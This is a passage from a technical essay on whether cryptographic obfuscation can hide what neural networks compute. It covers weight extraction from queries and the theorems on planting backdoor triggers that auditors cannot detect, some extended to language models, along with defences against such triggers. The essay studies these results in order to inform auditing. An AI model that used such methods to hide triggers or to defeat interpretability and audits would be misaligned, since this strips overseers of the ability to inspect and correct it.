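Most alternatives use lattice problems such as LWE, which have no known efficient quantum algorithm. Nobody has built iO from LWE alone, so these candidates publish extra information about the secrets and assume that it doesn't help an attacker. Some rely on circular security, which means that a scheme stays secure even when it encrypts its own secret key. Romain Gay and Rafael Pass, for example, combined this with an assumption that certain leaks about the encryption's randomness are harmless.

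Others use evasive LWE, an assumption Hoeteck Wee introduced in 2022. The attacker has a noisy version of SB, where S is secret and B is public, and a matrix K of small numbers such that BK = P. Multiplying the two gives the attacker a noisy version of SP. The assumption is, roughly, that K is useful for nothing else. If SB and SP look random when each has fresh noise, then the noisy SB must still look random to someone who has K.

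This is false in general. In 2024, Brzuska, Ünal and Woo constructed counterexamples to three "private-coin" variants, in which the attacker doesn't see all the random choices behind matrices such as P. *Simple and General Counterexamples for Private-Coin Evasive LWE* (Döttling, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple counterexample that applies to all known private-coin variants. *Zeroizing attacks against evasive and circular evasive LWE* (Agrawal, Modi and colleagues, 2025) extends the attacks to public-coin variants. In a zeroizing attack, the attacker combines values so that the main terms cancel and only noise remains, and noise that has passed through K has a structure that fresh noise lacks.

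A counterexample to a general assumption doesn't necessarily break an obfuscator, because the counterexample may use matrices that no real scheme would. Jain, Jin and colleagues know of no attack on one recent encryption scheme whose proof uses evasive LWE, and Suegami argues that small changes to his team's obfuscator would prevent the known attacks. But a security proof that relies on a false assumption gives no assurance, so these schemes need a narrower assumption or a different proof.

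Cryptographers have continued to propose others. Cini, Lai and Woo (2025), in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*, aim for a weaker kind of obfuscator, which may take as long as listing all the program's outputs. Montgomery and Patranabis (2025), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Ring Key-Homomorphic Weak PRFs*, start from pseudorandom functions with extra algebraic structure. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) show that, given subexponentially secure LWE, it would be enough to obfuscate pseudorandom functions in a suitable average-case sense. Cryptographers still have to build an obfuscator for this narrower class of functions. Branco and colleagues note that all current lattice-based candidates use non-standard assumptions, many of them already broken.

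### How much larger an obfuscated program must be

Lu and colleagues prove that obfuscation must make some programs larger. They consider circuits of s gates with several output bits. Unless efficient randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem, no efficient iO obfuscator can always keep its output to

$$s+\frac{s}{b\log s}+\lambda^c$$

gates, where b is a particular constant and c can be any constant. If such algorithms do exist, an obfuscator need not add any gates, because it can simply output the smallest equivalent circuit.

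The proof uses the problem of finding a small circuit for a function from its full table of outputs. For functions with several output bits, Lu and colleagues show that even getting close to the smallest circuit is NP-hard. More precisely, one can translate a puzzle into a table so that any solution gives a small circuit for the table, and any circuit close to that size gives a solution to the puzzle. The argument then runs as follows:

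1. Take a hash function that shrinks its input, and let the puzzle be to find an input with the same hash value as a given x. We already have one solution, x itself.
2. Translate x into a small circuit and obfuscate it. If the obfuscator adds very few gates, the result gives a solution x′.
3. Other solutions would have given circuits for the same table, and iO hides which circuit went in. So x′ can't depend noticeably on x, and is usually different from it.

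We have found two inputs with the same hash value, which should be infeasible with a secure hash function. Secure hash functions of the required kind exist if one-way functions do, and if NP is hard, iO would imply that one-way functions exist. So the obfuscator can't exist.

This lower bound would hardly discourage anyone from obfuscating a language model. At about 2,500 gates per multiplication, a model with 7 billion weights uses roughly 1.75 × 10^13 gates to process one token. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 44, so if b were 1, the bound would require only about 2 per cent more gates.

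According to Lu and colleagues, known methods can produce an obfuscated program about twice as long as the original, plus a term polynomial in the input length. For a large class of useful programs, Jain, Jin and colleagues get below a factor of two. They also show how to obfuscate only the secret part of a mostly public program, so that the obfuscated code doesn't grow with the public part. The guarantee covers pairs of programs with a proof of equivalence. In principle, someone could use this method to publish a network and obfuscate only a small addition to it.

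But these formulas omit the size of the fixed terms, which can be enormous.

### What people have actually obfuscated

In the method based on functional encryption, the repeated encryption inside each key takes a great deal of computation. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) replaces it with matrix multiplication. Its obfuscator outputs two matrices for each input bit, and the user multiplies together the ones that match her input. The product contains a secret that depends on every input bit. If the secret were the same for all inputs, she could recover it by subtracting one input's result from another's.

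In a revision from June 2026, Suegami and colleagues estimate that this makes the step at least 2^118 times faster. Decrypting the result is now the bottleneck, and they estimate that the matrix step takes less than 10^−31 per cent of the total running time. If the matrix step took a nanosecond, the whole evaluation would take more than 3 × 10^16 years. Their security proof also assumes private-coin evasive LWE and a new assumption called all-product LWE, and treats a hash function as an idealised component.

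Obfuscation has been measured only on very small circuits. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a podcast newsletter about Machina iO, reports that obfuscating a circuit with 4 input bits can take over 6 hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. The file is more than three times the size of a language model with 7 billion 16-bit weights. A circuit with 4 input bits has only 16 possible inputs, so a table of its outputs would achieve iO perfectly and take almost no time or storage.

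Even these figures may be too low for a secure version. Suegami explained in his 2025 slides that the team's implementation encrypted a fixed key rather than a whole circuit, and that its security parameters might be too optimistic. It also used a pseudorandom function that the team could not prove secure. *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO* (Suegami and Bottazzi, November 2025) describes the missing pieces as "technically concrete", provided that its lattice assumptions hold.

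PSE's roadmap, *Machina iO*, set a target of obfuscating programs with at least 64 input bits (64 bits can hold about four tokens) by the third quarter of 2026. It called this the first practical iO beyond the scale of a lookup table, and said the roadmap was 10 per cent complete.

In *HardCODE*, Saha, Sinha and colleagues (2025) claim the first practical demonstration of iO, with very small overheads. They obfuscated C-17, a standard test circuit with five inputs and six gates. But their method relies on tamper-proof hardware that stores a secret key, and on heuristic assumptions about block cipher design. An auditor who receives the device can't read the key, so she doesn't have white-box access to everything that runs. The demonstration therefore doesn't show that anyone can hide a program from an auditor who has its full code.

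None of these works reports obfuscating a neural network, even a small one. Processing a single token with the 7-billion-weight model takes about 3 × 10^12 times as many gates as C-17 contains.

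## What weights determine and what can be computed from them

Nobody has yet obfuscated a neural network with iO, so an auditor who receives a network today gets its weights as training left them. The weights determine everything about the network's behaviour, but so would a complete table of its outputs. An auditor without the weights could therefore answer the same questions about behaviour as an auditor with them, given enough queries and computing time.

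### Missing information and missing time

To separate these two limits, suppose the colleague can send only polynomially many queries but has unlimited time to work on the answers. He could then find the key of a pseudorandom function. If the key and the outputs have 128 bits each, a wrong key should match a given output with a probability of about 2^−128. After two queries, the expected number of wrong keys that match both outputs is about

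$$2^{128}\cdot\left(2^{-128}\right)^2=2^{-128}$$

The two outputs almost certainly determine the key, although finding it could require trying all 2^128 candidates. If the auditor can read the key in the code, her advantage is purely computational, because her colleague has enough information to find the key but not enough time.

Unlimited computing time wouldn't help a tester who can make only 10^18 guesses at the password program, because that many wrong guesses leave almost all the passwords possible. An auditor who reads the password in the code has information this tester lacks.

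The extra information that code gives an auditor, beyond what testing reveals, can be useless in practice. The code of the circuit C_y determines whether any input makes it output 1, which can't be determined with any feasible number of queries. But the auditor can't compute the answer from the code in reasonable time.

Someone with the weights and unlimited time still couldn't answer some questions about a network's history, because the weights don't fully record it. For example, cryptographers have proved that a trainer can tamper with some networks and still produce weights with almost the same probability distribution as those of honestly trained networks.

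### Grey-box obfuscation

Bitansky and Canetti, in *On Strong Simulation and Composable Point Obfuscation*, proposed in 2010 an obfuscation requirement that allows code to have a computational advantage over queries but no informational one. They called it virtual grey-box obfuscation. As with VBB, a simulator must match whatever an efficient adversary A learns from the obfuscated code, but the simulator now has unlimited time. For every A and every polynomial p, there must be a simulator S and a polynomial q such that, for every circuit C with sufficiently many input bits n,

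$$\Bigl|\Pr[A(O(C))=1]-\Pr[S^{C[q(n)]}(1^{|C|})=1]\Bigr|\le \frac{1}{p(n)}$$

where C[q(n)] answers at most q(n) queries. Bitansky and Canetti also showed that iO is equivalent to a requirement of this form with no limit on queries either. With unlimited queries and time, the simulator can learn the whole function, find some circuit of the right size that computes it, obfuscate that circuit and run A on the result.

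| Requirement | Simulator's queries | Simulator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual black-box | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Virtual grey-box | Polynomial | Unlimited |
| iO | Unlimited | Unlimited |

How much grey-box obfuscation protects depends on the program. A grey-box obfuscator must hide a stored password, because a simulator limited to a few queries can't find the password however long it runs. The obfuscator may reveal the key of a pseudorandom function, though, since such a simulator can find that key. Bitansky and Canetti therefore don't expect grey-box obfuscation to turn private-key encryption into public-key encryption.

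Bitansky and Canetti applied the grey-box definition to several programs that store related passwords. An adversary with one obfuscated password program can do little more than recognise a limited list of passwords, and the simulator can try the same list. With t programs, finding one password may change which guesses are worth making about the others, and the total number of relevant guesses grows like n^t. If t grows with n, a simulator with limited time can't prepare such a list, but one with unlimited time can work out the relevant guesses as it goes and needs to try only a few of them. They used this argument to prove that an existing password obfuscator protects any polynomial number of related passwords in the grey-box sense, under a strong version of the Diffie-Hellman assumption.

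Four years later, Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, in *On Virtual Grey Box Obfuscation for General Circuits*, found an equivalent definition without a simulator. Ordinary iO hides which of two circuits the programmer used only if they agree on every input. Their "strong iO" also covers circuits picked at random from two collections, if on each fixed input nearly all circuits in both collections give the same output. A program with a randomly chosen trigger meets this condition, because any fixed input is almost certainly not the trigger. A grey-box obfuscator would therefore hide the trigger without the pseudorandom-generator branch that the argument from iO needed.

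To prove the equivalence, Bitansky and colleagues describe a simulator that starts with every circuit C could be. It repeatedly queries the input that splits the remaining candidates most evenly, and discards those whose output differs from C's. It stops when no query is certain to remove at least a fraction ε of the candidates, which means that nearly all of them agree on any given input. Starting from N candidates, this takes at most about (log N)/ε queries. The simulator then uses a few more queries to check for exceptional circuits that A could distinguish from the rest. The number of queries stays polynomial because log N is roughly the length of the circuit's description, but choosing each query may take exponential time.

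### Whether grey-box obfuscation is possible for all programs

Barak and colleagues' unobfuscatable functions rule out grey-box obfuscation for Turing machines. In that proof, the colleague had to guess a random string *a* to get anything but zeros from either part of the program. More computing time wouldn't have improved his guesses, so the auditor's advantage came from having more information.

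The same argument fails for circuits. In Barak et al.'construction, the circuit D outputs encrypted bits of a, and only limited computing time stops the colleague from decrypting them. With unlimited time, he could use D to XOR an encrypted bit with itself, which always gives an encryption of 0. Each such answer has the form (r, f_K(r)) and reveals one bit of the pseudorandom function's output. If the key K has 128 bits, about 256 answers with different values of r would almost certainly leave only one possible key. He could then decrypt a, query C on it and receive b, so this function separates the auditor only from a colleague with limited time.

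Bitansky and colleagues knew of no other result that ruled out grey-box obfuscation for all circuits. They constructed it for circuits of logarithmic depth, under an assumption about multilinear maps, the tool used in the first iO candidates. A year later, Bellare, Stepanovs and Tessaro (2015), in *Contention in Cryptoland*, proved that grey-box obfuscation for all circuits is impossible if a certain assumption about Diffie-Hellman inversion holds. Canetti had introduced that assumption in 1997, and cryptographers had used it to obfuscate password programs. The proof doesn't show whether the obfuscation is impossible, the assumption is false, or both.

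*Simulation-Secure Functional Encryption in the Bounded Storage Model* (2023) achieves grey-box obfuscation for all polynomial-size circuits by limiting the attacker's quantum memory instead of her computing time. The user receives the program as a stream that she can't store, so the result doesn't apply to an auditor who has a file of weights.

### Recovering the weights from queries

For some networks, a person who can only query the network can still recover its weights. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov did this for small ReLU networks in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), treating the weights like the secret key of a cipher.

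A ReLU network is piecewise linear. If an input moves along a straight line, the output changes at a constant rate until some neuron switches on or off, and there the graph has a kink. The colleague can find a kink by comparing slopes at the two ends of a segment and repeatedly halving the segment. Suppose a network has one hidden layer, and x is an input at which neuron j is just switching. Let e_i be a step of length 1 in the i-th input, w_ji the neuron's weight on that input and v_j its outgoing weight. For a small ε,

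$$\frac{f(x+\varepsilon e_i)+f(x-\varepsilon e_i)-2f(x)}{\varepsilon}=v_j\,|w_{ji}|$$

because the contributions of all the other neurons cancel. Repeating this for each input gives the sizes of all the neuron's incoming weights, up to the common factor v_j.

Moving two inputs at once shows whether their weights have the same sign. Suppose a neuron has incoming weights 3 and −2 and outgoing weight 2. The kink has size 6 when only the first input moves and size 4 when only the second does. When both move together, equal signs would give 10, but the colleague measures 2, so the signs are opposite. He still has to find out which side of the kink the neuron is active on. Once he knows a whole layer, he can calculate its outputs and attack the next layer in the same way.

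The table gives some of Carlini and colleagues' results. An architecture of 784-128-1 means 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and one output.

| Architecture | Weights | Queries | Largest error in a weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | 140,000 | 7 × 10^−12 |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 7 × 10^−9 |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 1 × 10^−12 |
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 600,000 | 8 × 10^−10 |
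| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3 million | 1.4 × 10^−9 |

The largest of these networks recognised handwritten digits. Extracting it took under an hour and about 30 queries per weight, and the copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 3 × 10^−8 on any input. Barak and colleagues had noted that having a program's code gives no advantage over querying it when the function can be learned exactly from queries. The extraction comes very close to that, and someone who could only query the original can then inspect the copy.

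The attack assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any real numbers as inputs and sees the raw numerical output. It also assumes 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits. The kink formula subtracts nearly equal numbers, so rounding to the three or so digits of a typical 16-bit format would often hide the result.

### How far extraction has come

The 2020 attack needs only polynomially many queries, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons because it has to search for each neuron's sign. ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) differ only by the linear function z, so a kink looks the same whichever side is active. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab et al., 2024) gives a method for determining the signs in polynomial time. The method took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer for an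 image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million weights. The earlier approach would have searched all 2^256 combinations of signs for a layer of 256 neurons. The auditor's advantage over someone attacking this network with queries had been computational, and the better algorithm removed much of it.

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues extracted nearly a million weights from an image classifier with 832 hidden neurons, without assuming access to numerical outputs. Their method, described in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2025), uses only the predicted label, such as "dog" or "car", and traces the boundaries where it changes.

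In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen et al. (2026) show that the colleague can also work out the architecture, though he again needs raw outputs. He guesses the width of a layer, starting at 1, and runs part of the extraction. If his guess is too large by m neurons, the weight vectors he recovers for the next layer end in exactly m zeros. He uses a separate test to detect when he has reached the last hidden layer. Shen et al. carried out complete attacks on a range of fully connected ReLU networks.

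In 2020, Carlini and colleagues thought only the ReLU assumption was essential. Cryptanalysts have since published attacks on networks with other activation functions and on attention models. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) covers convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) defeats a defence that owners apply during training.

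Recovering a language model's weights is much harder. A model with 7 billion weights is nearly 6,000 times larger than the 1.2-million-weight classifier, and its users normally send tokens, not arbitrary real numbers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered only the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than 20 dollars. That layer turns h internal numbers into a score for each of tens of thousands of tokens, so the lists of scores for different prompts all lie in a space of only h dimensions. They measured this dimension and found that h was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. The scores determine the layer up to multiplication by an unknown invertible h × h matrix.

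### Why some networks resist extraction

Neural networks can compute pseudorandom functions, which no efficient algorithm can learn from queries, so extraction can't work on every network. The password network shows how much depends on the permitted inputs. Give the threshold neuron from the password example a ReLU activation, so that it outputs

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_i \sigma_i x_i - t + 1\Bigr)$$

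where σ_i is +1 if the i-th bit of the password is 1 and −1 if it is 0, and t is the number of 1s. On strings of bits, it still accepts only the password. But if the colleague can submit any real numbers, he can set one input to 1,000 and the rest to 0. The output is positive exactly when that bit of the password is 1. He learns the whole password in 128 queries.

The designer can prevent this by clipping each input to the range from 0 to 1, which takes two ReLU neurons per input. Large numbers then act like ordinary bits. Fractions don't help the colleague much either, because the output is above 0 only if the distances of all the inputs from the correct bits add up to less than 1. This holds for 1/128! of the possible inputs, or about 3 × 10^−216, so he has no realistic chance of finding the kinks he would need to measure.

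The networks in these experiments mostly had neurons that switch on and off at inputs that are easy to reach. A trained network could be easy to extract this way over most of its inputs and still contain a few neurons that switch only at very rare inputs. An auditor looking for a trigger might care most about those neurons, so a copy that matches the original on every tested input may still lack the trigger.

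### What queries leave undetermined

Even perfect extraction recovers the weights only up to changes that don't affect the function. Let A and b be the weights and biases of one ReLU layer, and B the weights of the next. For any reordering P of the neurons and any diagonal matrix D of positive scale factors,

$$B\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax+b)=\bigl(BD^{-1}P^{-1}\bigr)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(PDAx+PDb\bigr)$$

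For the 784-128-1 network, this leaves 128! possible orders of the hidden neurons (about 4 × 10^215) and 128 unknown scale factors, however many queries the colleague makes. He also can't learn anything about a neuron that no input switches on, so its weights could encode a message that only someone with the file can read.

Transformers allow more changes of this kind. An attention head, the component that decides which earlier tokens to draw on, uses its weight matrices W_Q and W_K only through the product W_Q W_K^T. Replacing W_Q by W_Q M and W_K by W_K (M^−1)^T leaves this product the same for any invertible matrix M. In GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights, M has 64 × 64 entries. Each of the model's 144 heads has two such pairs of matrices, each with its own M, so the choices of M involve about 1.2 million numbers, equal to 1 per cent of the number of weights.

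An auditor learns nothing about a network's behaviour from knowing which neuron is number 57. But interpretability tools work on particular neurons, heads and directions, so this kind of change might still affect their results.

### An attempt to confuse interpretability tools

Florencio and Barton (2025) tested this with GPT-2 small in *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*. They were interested in privacy schemes that reorder a model's internal values or transform them with secret linear maps, but in the experiment they randomly shuffled the numbers that stand for tokens and trained a new model from scratch on 10 billion tokens of educational text. They compared it with the standard GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", where the right continuation is "Mary".

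One tool splits the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" into contributions from each head. In both models, heads 9.6 and 9.9 (numbers 6 and 9 in layer 9) contributed most to the right answer, while heads 10.7 and 11.10 reduced the preference for it. The other tool, activation patching, copies internal values from a run on one sentence into a run on another to see which values change the answer. In the standard model, the relevant information moved from the repeated name to the end of the sentence mainly in layers 6 to 8. In the new model, the pattern was more spread out, and the last three layers were still changing the result. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 also no longer had a consistently positive effect.

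Florencio and Barton conclude that shuffling the token numbers preserves the overall circuit but makes detailed analysis harder. Their experiment can't show that shuffling makes analysis harder. Training starts from random token vectors, all drawn from the same distribution, so training with shuffled numbers is the same random process as training with the original ones, apart from the labels. The differences between the resulting models must come from something else, such as the training data or the random starting weights.

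The agreement on head numbers is also surprising, because the heads in a layer are interchangeable before training. Even if two heads in layer 9 of a new model take on the same role, the chance that their numbers also match is only 1 in 66. A better test would apply a reordering or a linear map to a trained model and adjust the neighbouring weights to compensate. This would leave the computation unchanged, so any difference in the findings would come from the tools.

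### What weights reveal about training data

Two networks that compute the same function may have been trained on different data, so questions about training data are not semantic. Membership inference means trying to determine whether a particular record, such as a photograph, was in a network's training data. Networks usually have a lower loss (a measure of error) on records they trained on. Someone without the weights can calculate the loss on a record if the network returns probabilities and they know the record's correct label. Researchers disagree about whether they could learn more from the weights.

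Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, argue that the loss is enough. They assume that training produces weights θ with probability proportional to e^(−L(θ)/T), where L(θ) is the total loss on the training data and T measures how random training is. The argument is simplest if all the other training records are known. Adding a record z multiplies the probability of θ by e^(−ℓ(θ,z)/T), where ℓ(θ,z) is the loss on z, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. So

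$$\frac{\Pr[\theta \mid z \text{ included}]}{\Pr[\theta \mid z \text{ not included}]}=\exp\left(\frac{\tau(z)-\ell(\theta,z)}{T}\right)$$

The threshold τ(z) depends on the record z and on the other training data, but not on the weights θ. The weights therefore provide evidence about whether z was in the training data only through the loss on z. Calculating τ(z) exactly would require averaging over all possible networks, so practical attacks approximate it.

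Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) dispute the assumption about training in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*. Networks are normally trained by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a small random batch of data. The randomness of the result depends on the data and on how sharply the loss curves in different directions. Suri and colleagues use a theory of how this process behaves near a minimum of the loss to derive a test that also needs the gradient of the loss on z and the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, both with respect to the weights. Their attack assumes access to the other training records, which an auditor working for the developer might have but an outsider usually would not. The matrix has a row and a column for every weight, so the method also takes a lot of computation for large networks.

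Each paper's conclusion follows from its model of training, and Suri and colleagues' model is closer to what developers do. But both papers compare the weights with the loss on a single record, and black-box access allows much more. Someone who extracts the network can calculate gradients and second derivatives from the copy. The order of the neurons doesn't affect a test that uses these, but their scales can, because rescaling a neuron changes its gradients. The copy would lose any information in the original scales.

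The arbitrary order of neurons can be an obstacle for an auditor who has the weights. A common way to detect whether a record was in a network's training data is to train similar networks with and without the record and learn how they differ. Cretu, Jones and colleagues found in *Re-aligning Shadow Models can Improve White-box Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) that networks trained from different random starting weights are hard to compare because corresponding neurons end up in different positions. Matching the neurons first made attacks that use the weights more accurate, sometimes significantly.

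## What has been proved about hidden triggers in networks

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the example of a bank that pays a firm to train a network to approve or reject loan applications. The bank can measure the network's accuracy on past applications, but the firm may know how to get any application approved by changing it slightly, such as by altering a few digits of the requested amount. They call a secret, planted trigger like this a "backdoor", and ask whether the bank could ever find it. Cryptographers have proved that some networks can contain a backdoor that even an auditor with all the weights can't detect, although she may still be able to protect herself against it.

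### Three grades of undetectability

Compare a network h from honest training with a network h̃ from a trainer who has planted a trigger. Both are random, because training involves random choices. A test T examines one network and outputs 1 for "tampered" or 0 for "honest". Its advantage is

$$\Bigl|\Pr[T(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[T(h)=1]\Bigr|$$

The trigger is undetectable to queries if this advantage is negligible for every efficient test that can only query the network. It is undetectable to efficient readers if the advantage is negligible for every efficient test that can read all the weights. It is undetectable to any reader if no test has more than a small advantage, even with all the weights and unlimited time.

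Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, then triggers that are undetectable to queries can be planted under every training method. Without the trainer's secret, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the tampered network differs from the original, even with the weights. But this construction isn't designed to hide the added machinery, so an auditor with the weights might recognise it and remove it, as with the comparison in the circuit C_y.

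Two theorems cover efficient readers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that a trainer can hide a trigger from such readers in certain networks with one hidden layer of random features, if standard lattice problems are hard. A version for ReLU networks assumes instead that it is hard to find a large group of mutually joined vertices hidden in a random graph. The trigger stays hidden even if the reader has the training data and the random numbers the trainer used. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) proves that a trainer can hide a trigger from efficient readers after any training method, if one-way functions and iO exist and honest trainers also obfuscate their networks with iO before releasing them. The paper extends the result to language models by assuming a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking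 text.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa prove a limit on how well even a reader with unlimited time can detect a planted trigger. The result covers deep networks whose first layer compresses n inputs into m random combinations, and whose inputs and later layers meet certain constraints. In such a network, a trainer can plant a trigger that gives any test an advantage of at most about √(m/n) in detecting it. This bound needs no unproved assumption. They assume that lattice problems are hard only to show that nobody else can do what the trainer can.

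### What the strongest theorem covers

Bogdanov and colleagues state three constraints. The first layer must be a matrix of normally distributed random numbers with fewer outputs than inputs, and it must stay fixed during training. The later layers must not stretch or shrink the distance between two internal states too much. The inputs must be whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

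The constraint on later layers rules out the ordinary ReLU, so Bogdanov and colleagues use a "leaky" version that multiplies negative numbers by a constant such as 0.01 instead of 0. It also rules out later layers with fewer outputs than inputs, which excludes most classifiers because they end in one output per category. For their demonstration, they trained a network that turns small pictures of clothing into lists of numbers. A separate linear classifier then used those lists to identify the type of garment correctly in about 89 per cent of test images. Today's language models don't have a frozen random first layer of this kind, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

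The trigger's effect is also less dramatic than approving a loan. Adding it to any input changes the input considerably but leaves the network's output almost the same. Someone who knows the trigger could make an image-comparison system treat two different images as a match. Nobody without the trigger can efficiently find a pair of inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close, and the trainer's advantage grows roughly like 2^(n/m).

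Almost all honestly trained networks of this kind must also contain such triggers. Otherwise, a reader with unlimited time could identify the tampered networks by searching for a trigger. The only difference tampering makes is that the trainer knows a trigger, and even a perfect reading of the weights could hardly reveal what the trainer knows.

The bound √(m/n) is small for large n but not negligible. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an efficient test whose advantage over guessing nearly reaches it. The test relies on the squares of the first-layer weights, which add up to slightly less in a tampered network. With a million inputs and m = 1,000, √(m/n) is about 0.03, so the test does little better than guessing on a single network. But an auditor who received many thousands of networks from the same trainer could combine the results, which would not help if the advantage were negligible.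 In the clothing demonstration, n is 784 and m is 256, so √(m/n) is 0.57 and the theorem guarantees little. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact distance for particular sizes to future work.

They also criticise both earlier results about efficient readers. In the lattice-based construction from 2022, someone who doesn't know the secret can efficiently find changes to inputs that work better than the planted ones, so the trigger, though well hidden, gives its holder no real advantage. The 2024 theorem requires even the honest networks to contain obfuscated circuits, and an auditor who found one of these networks today would have reason to be suspicious of that alone.

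### Checking an input instead of the network

These theorems concern whether an auditor can tell that a network has a trigger. She may only need to know whether to trust its output on the input in front of her. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game between an attacker and a defender who has the full description of a function. Let F be a class of functions from n-bit strings to 0 or 1, such as the functions that circuits of a certain size can compute. The game has four steps:

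1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, picks a function f from F and a probability distribution D over inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x\* from D.
3. The attacker picks a second function f\* from F. It must differ from f on x\*, but a random input from D may fall where the two functions differ with probability at most ε.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f\* with x\*. She can draw more random inputs from D, and must then say which case she is in.

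The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

The attacker has to choose f before he learns the trigger. This matters, for example, when F is the class of password functions, each of which outputs 1 on a single string. If he could see x\* first, he could let f be the function with password x\* and f\* a function with a random password. Whether the defender received f or f\*, she would see a function with a random password and a random input on which it outputs 0, so she could only guess. When he has to choose f first, f almost certainly outputs 0 on the random trigger, so f\* must output 1. The defender wins by rejecting any input on which the function outputs 1.

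### A defender with unlimited time

How well an unlimited defender can do depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of F. This is the largest number d for which there are d inputs such that F contains a function for each of the 2^d ways of labelling them with 0s and 1s. Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest confidence she can achieve is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)\right)$$

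where Θ(dε) stands for dε up to a constant factor.

She predicts what the original function would output on the given input, without using the output she sees there. To do this, she draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the function she was given, and makes her prediction from these examples. The batch is small enough that it probably contains no input on which f and f\* differ. She repeats this with new batches and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the output she sees, she concludes that the input is the trigger. Her chance of losing is at most about 15dε.

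If ε is too large, this can't work. The attacker can let D be uniform over d inputs that F can label in every possible way, and choose f at random among these labellings. Changing f's output on one of these inputs gives a function that looks just as normal as f.

For a network with a yes-or-no output and 7 billion 16-bit weights, the description has 1.12 × 10^11 bits, and d can't be larger than that. If the attacker changes the output on only one of 2^128 equally likely inputs, her chance of losing is at most about

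$$15\times 1.12\times 10^{11}\times 2^{-128}\approx 5\times 10^{-27}$$

The defender therefore has more than enough information to recognise the trigger. But the prediction method behind this bound takes exponential time.

### A defender with limited time

A class is efficiently learnable if an efficient algorithm can almost always use random labelled examples to find a program that is wrong on only a small fraction of inputs. Christiano and colleagues show that every such class is efficiently defendable when ε is small enough, because the defender can use the learning algorithm to make her predictions.

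Some defendable classes can't be learned efficiently, at least if programs can call a shared random function. One example is a class of 2^n functions with random outputs. It can't be learned efficiently, but any two of its functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f\* that stays close to f. The class stays defendable even if the attacker may add one exception to each function, as long as the exception is written openly in the code, where the defender can look it up. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions would give an example without the shared random function.

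*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) proves a result for defenders about triggers that an attacker plants only through the training data. The theorem also depends on learnability, because it covers only kinds of trigger that an efficient algorithm can learn to recognise. It assumes that the defender has examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers. It doesn't contradict the 2022 theorem, where the trainer also controls the random numbers used in training.

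For decision trees, the defender can do much better than by learning. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time and branches until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can run the given tree once and reject the input if it reaches a very deep leaf. Each leaf at depth k receives a fraction 2^−k of all inputs, so in a tree with at most 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches depth 20 or more with probability at most 1,000 × 2^−20, which is less than 0.1 per cent.

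Suppose the trigger reaches depth k in f and depth k\* in f\*. The two trees disagree on every input that follows the trigger's path in both trees, and these inputs make up at least 2^−(k+k\*) of all inputs. Since the trees may disagree on at most 2^−40 of all inputs, k + k\* must be at least 40. Since k is almost certainly below 20, k\* is almost certainly above 20. A defender who rejects inputs at depth 20 or more is therefore wrong less than once in 1,000 games.

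Christiano and colleagues call this defence "mechanistic" because it uses the way the program computes its output. A defender limited to queries could learn the tree and then take a vote, but known learning algorithms generally need a number of queries that grows at least in proportion to n. A defender who can read the code can do the same job with a single run.

For other programs, it may be harder to find something like the depth of a leaf. A natural idea for logical formulas is to look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. It is equivalent to

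$$(x_1\wedge x_2\wedge\cdots\wedge x_{n-1})\vee(x_n\wedge x_{n-1})$$

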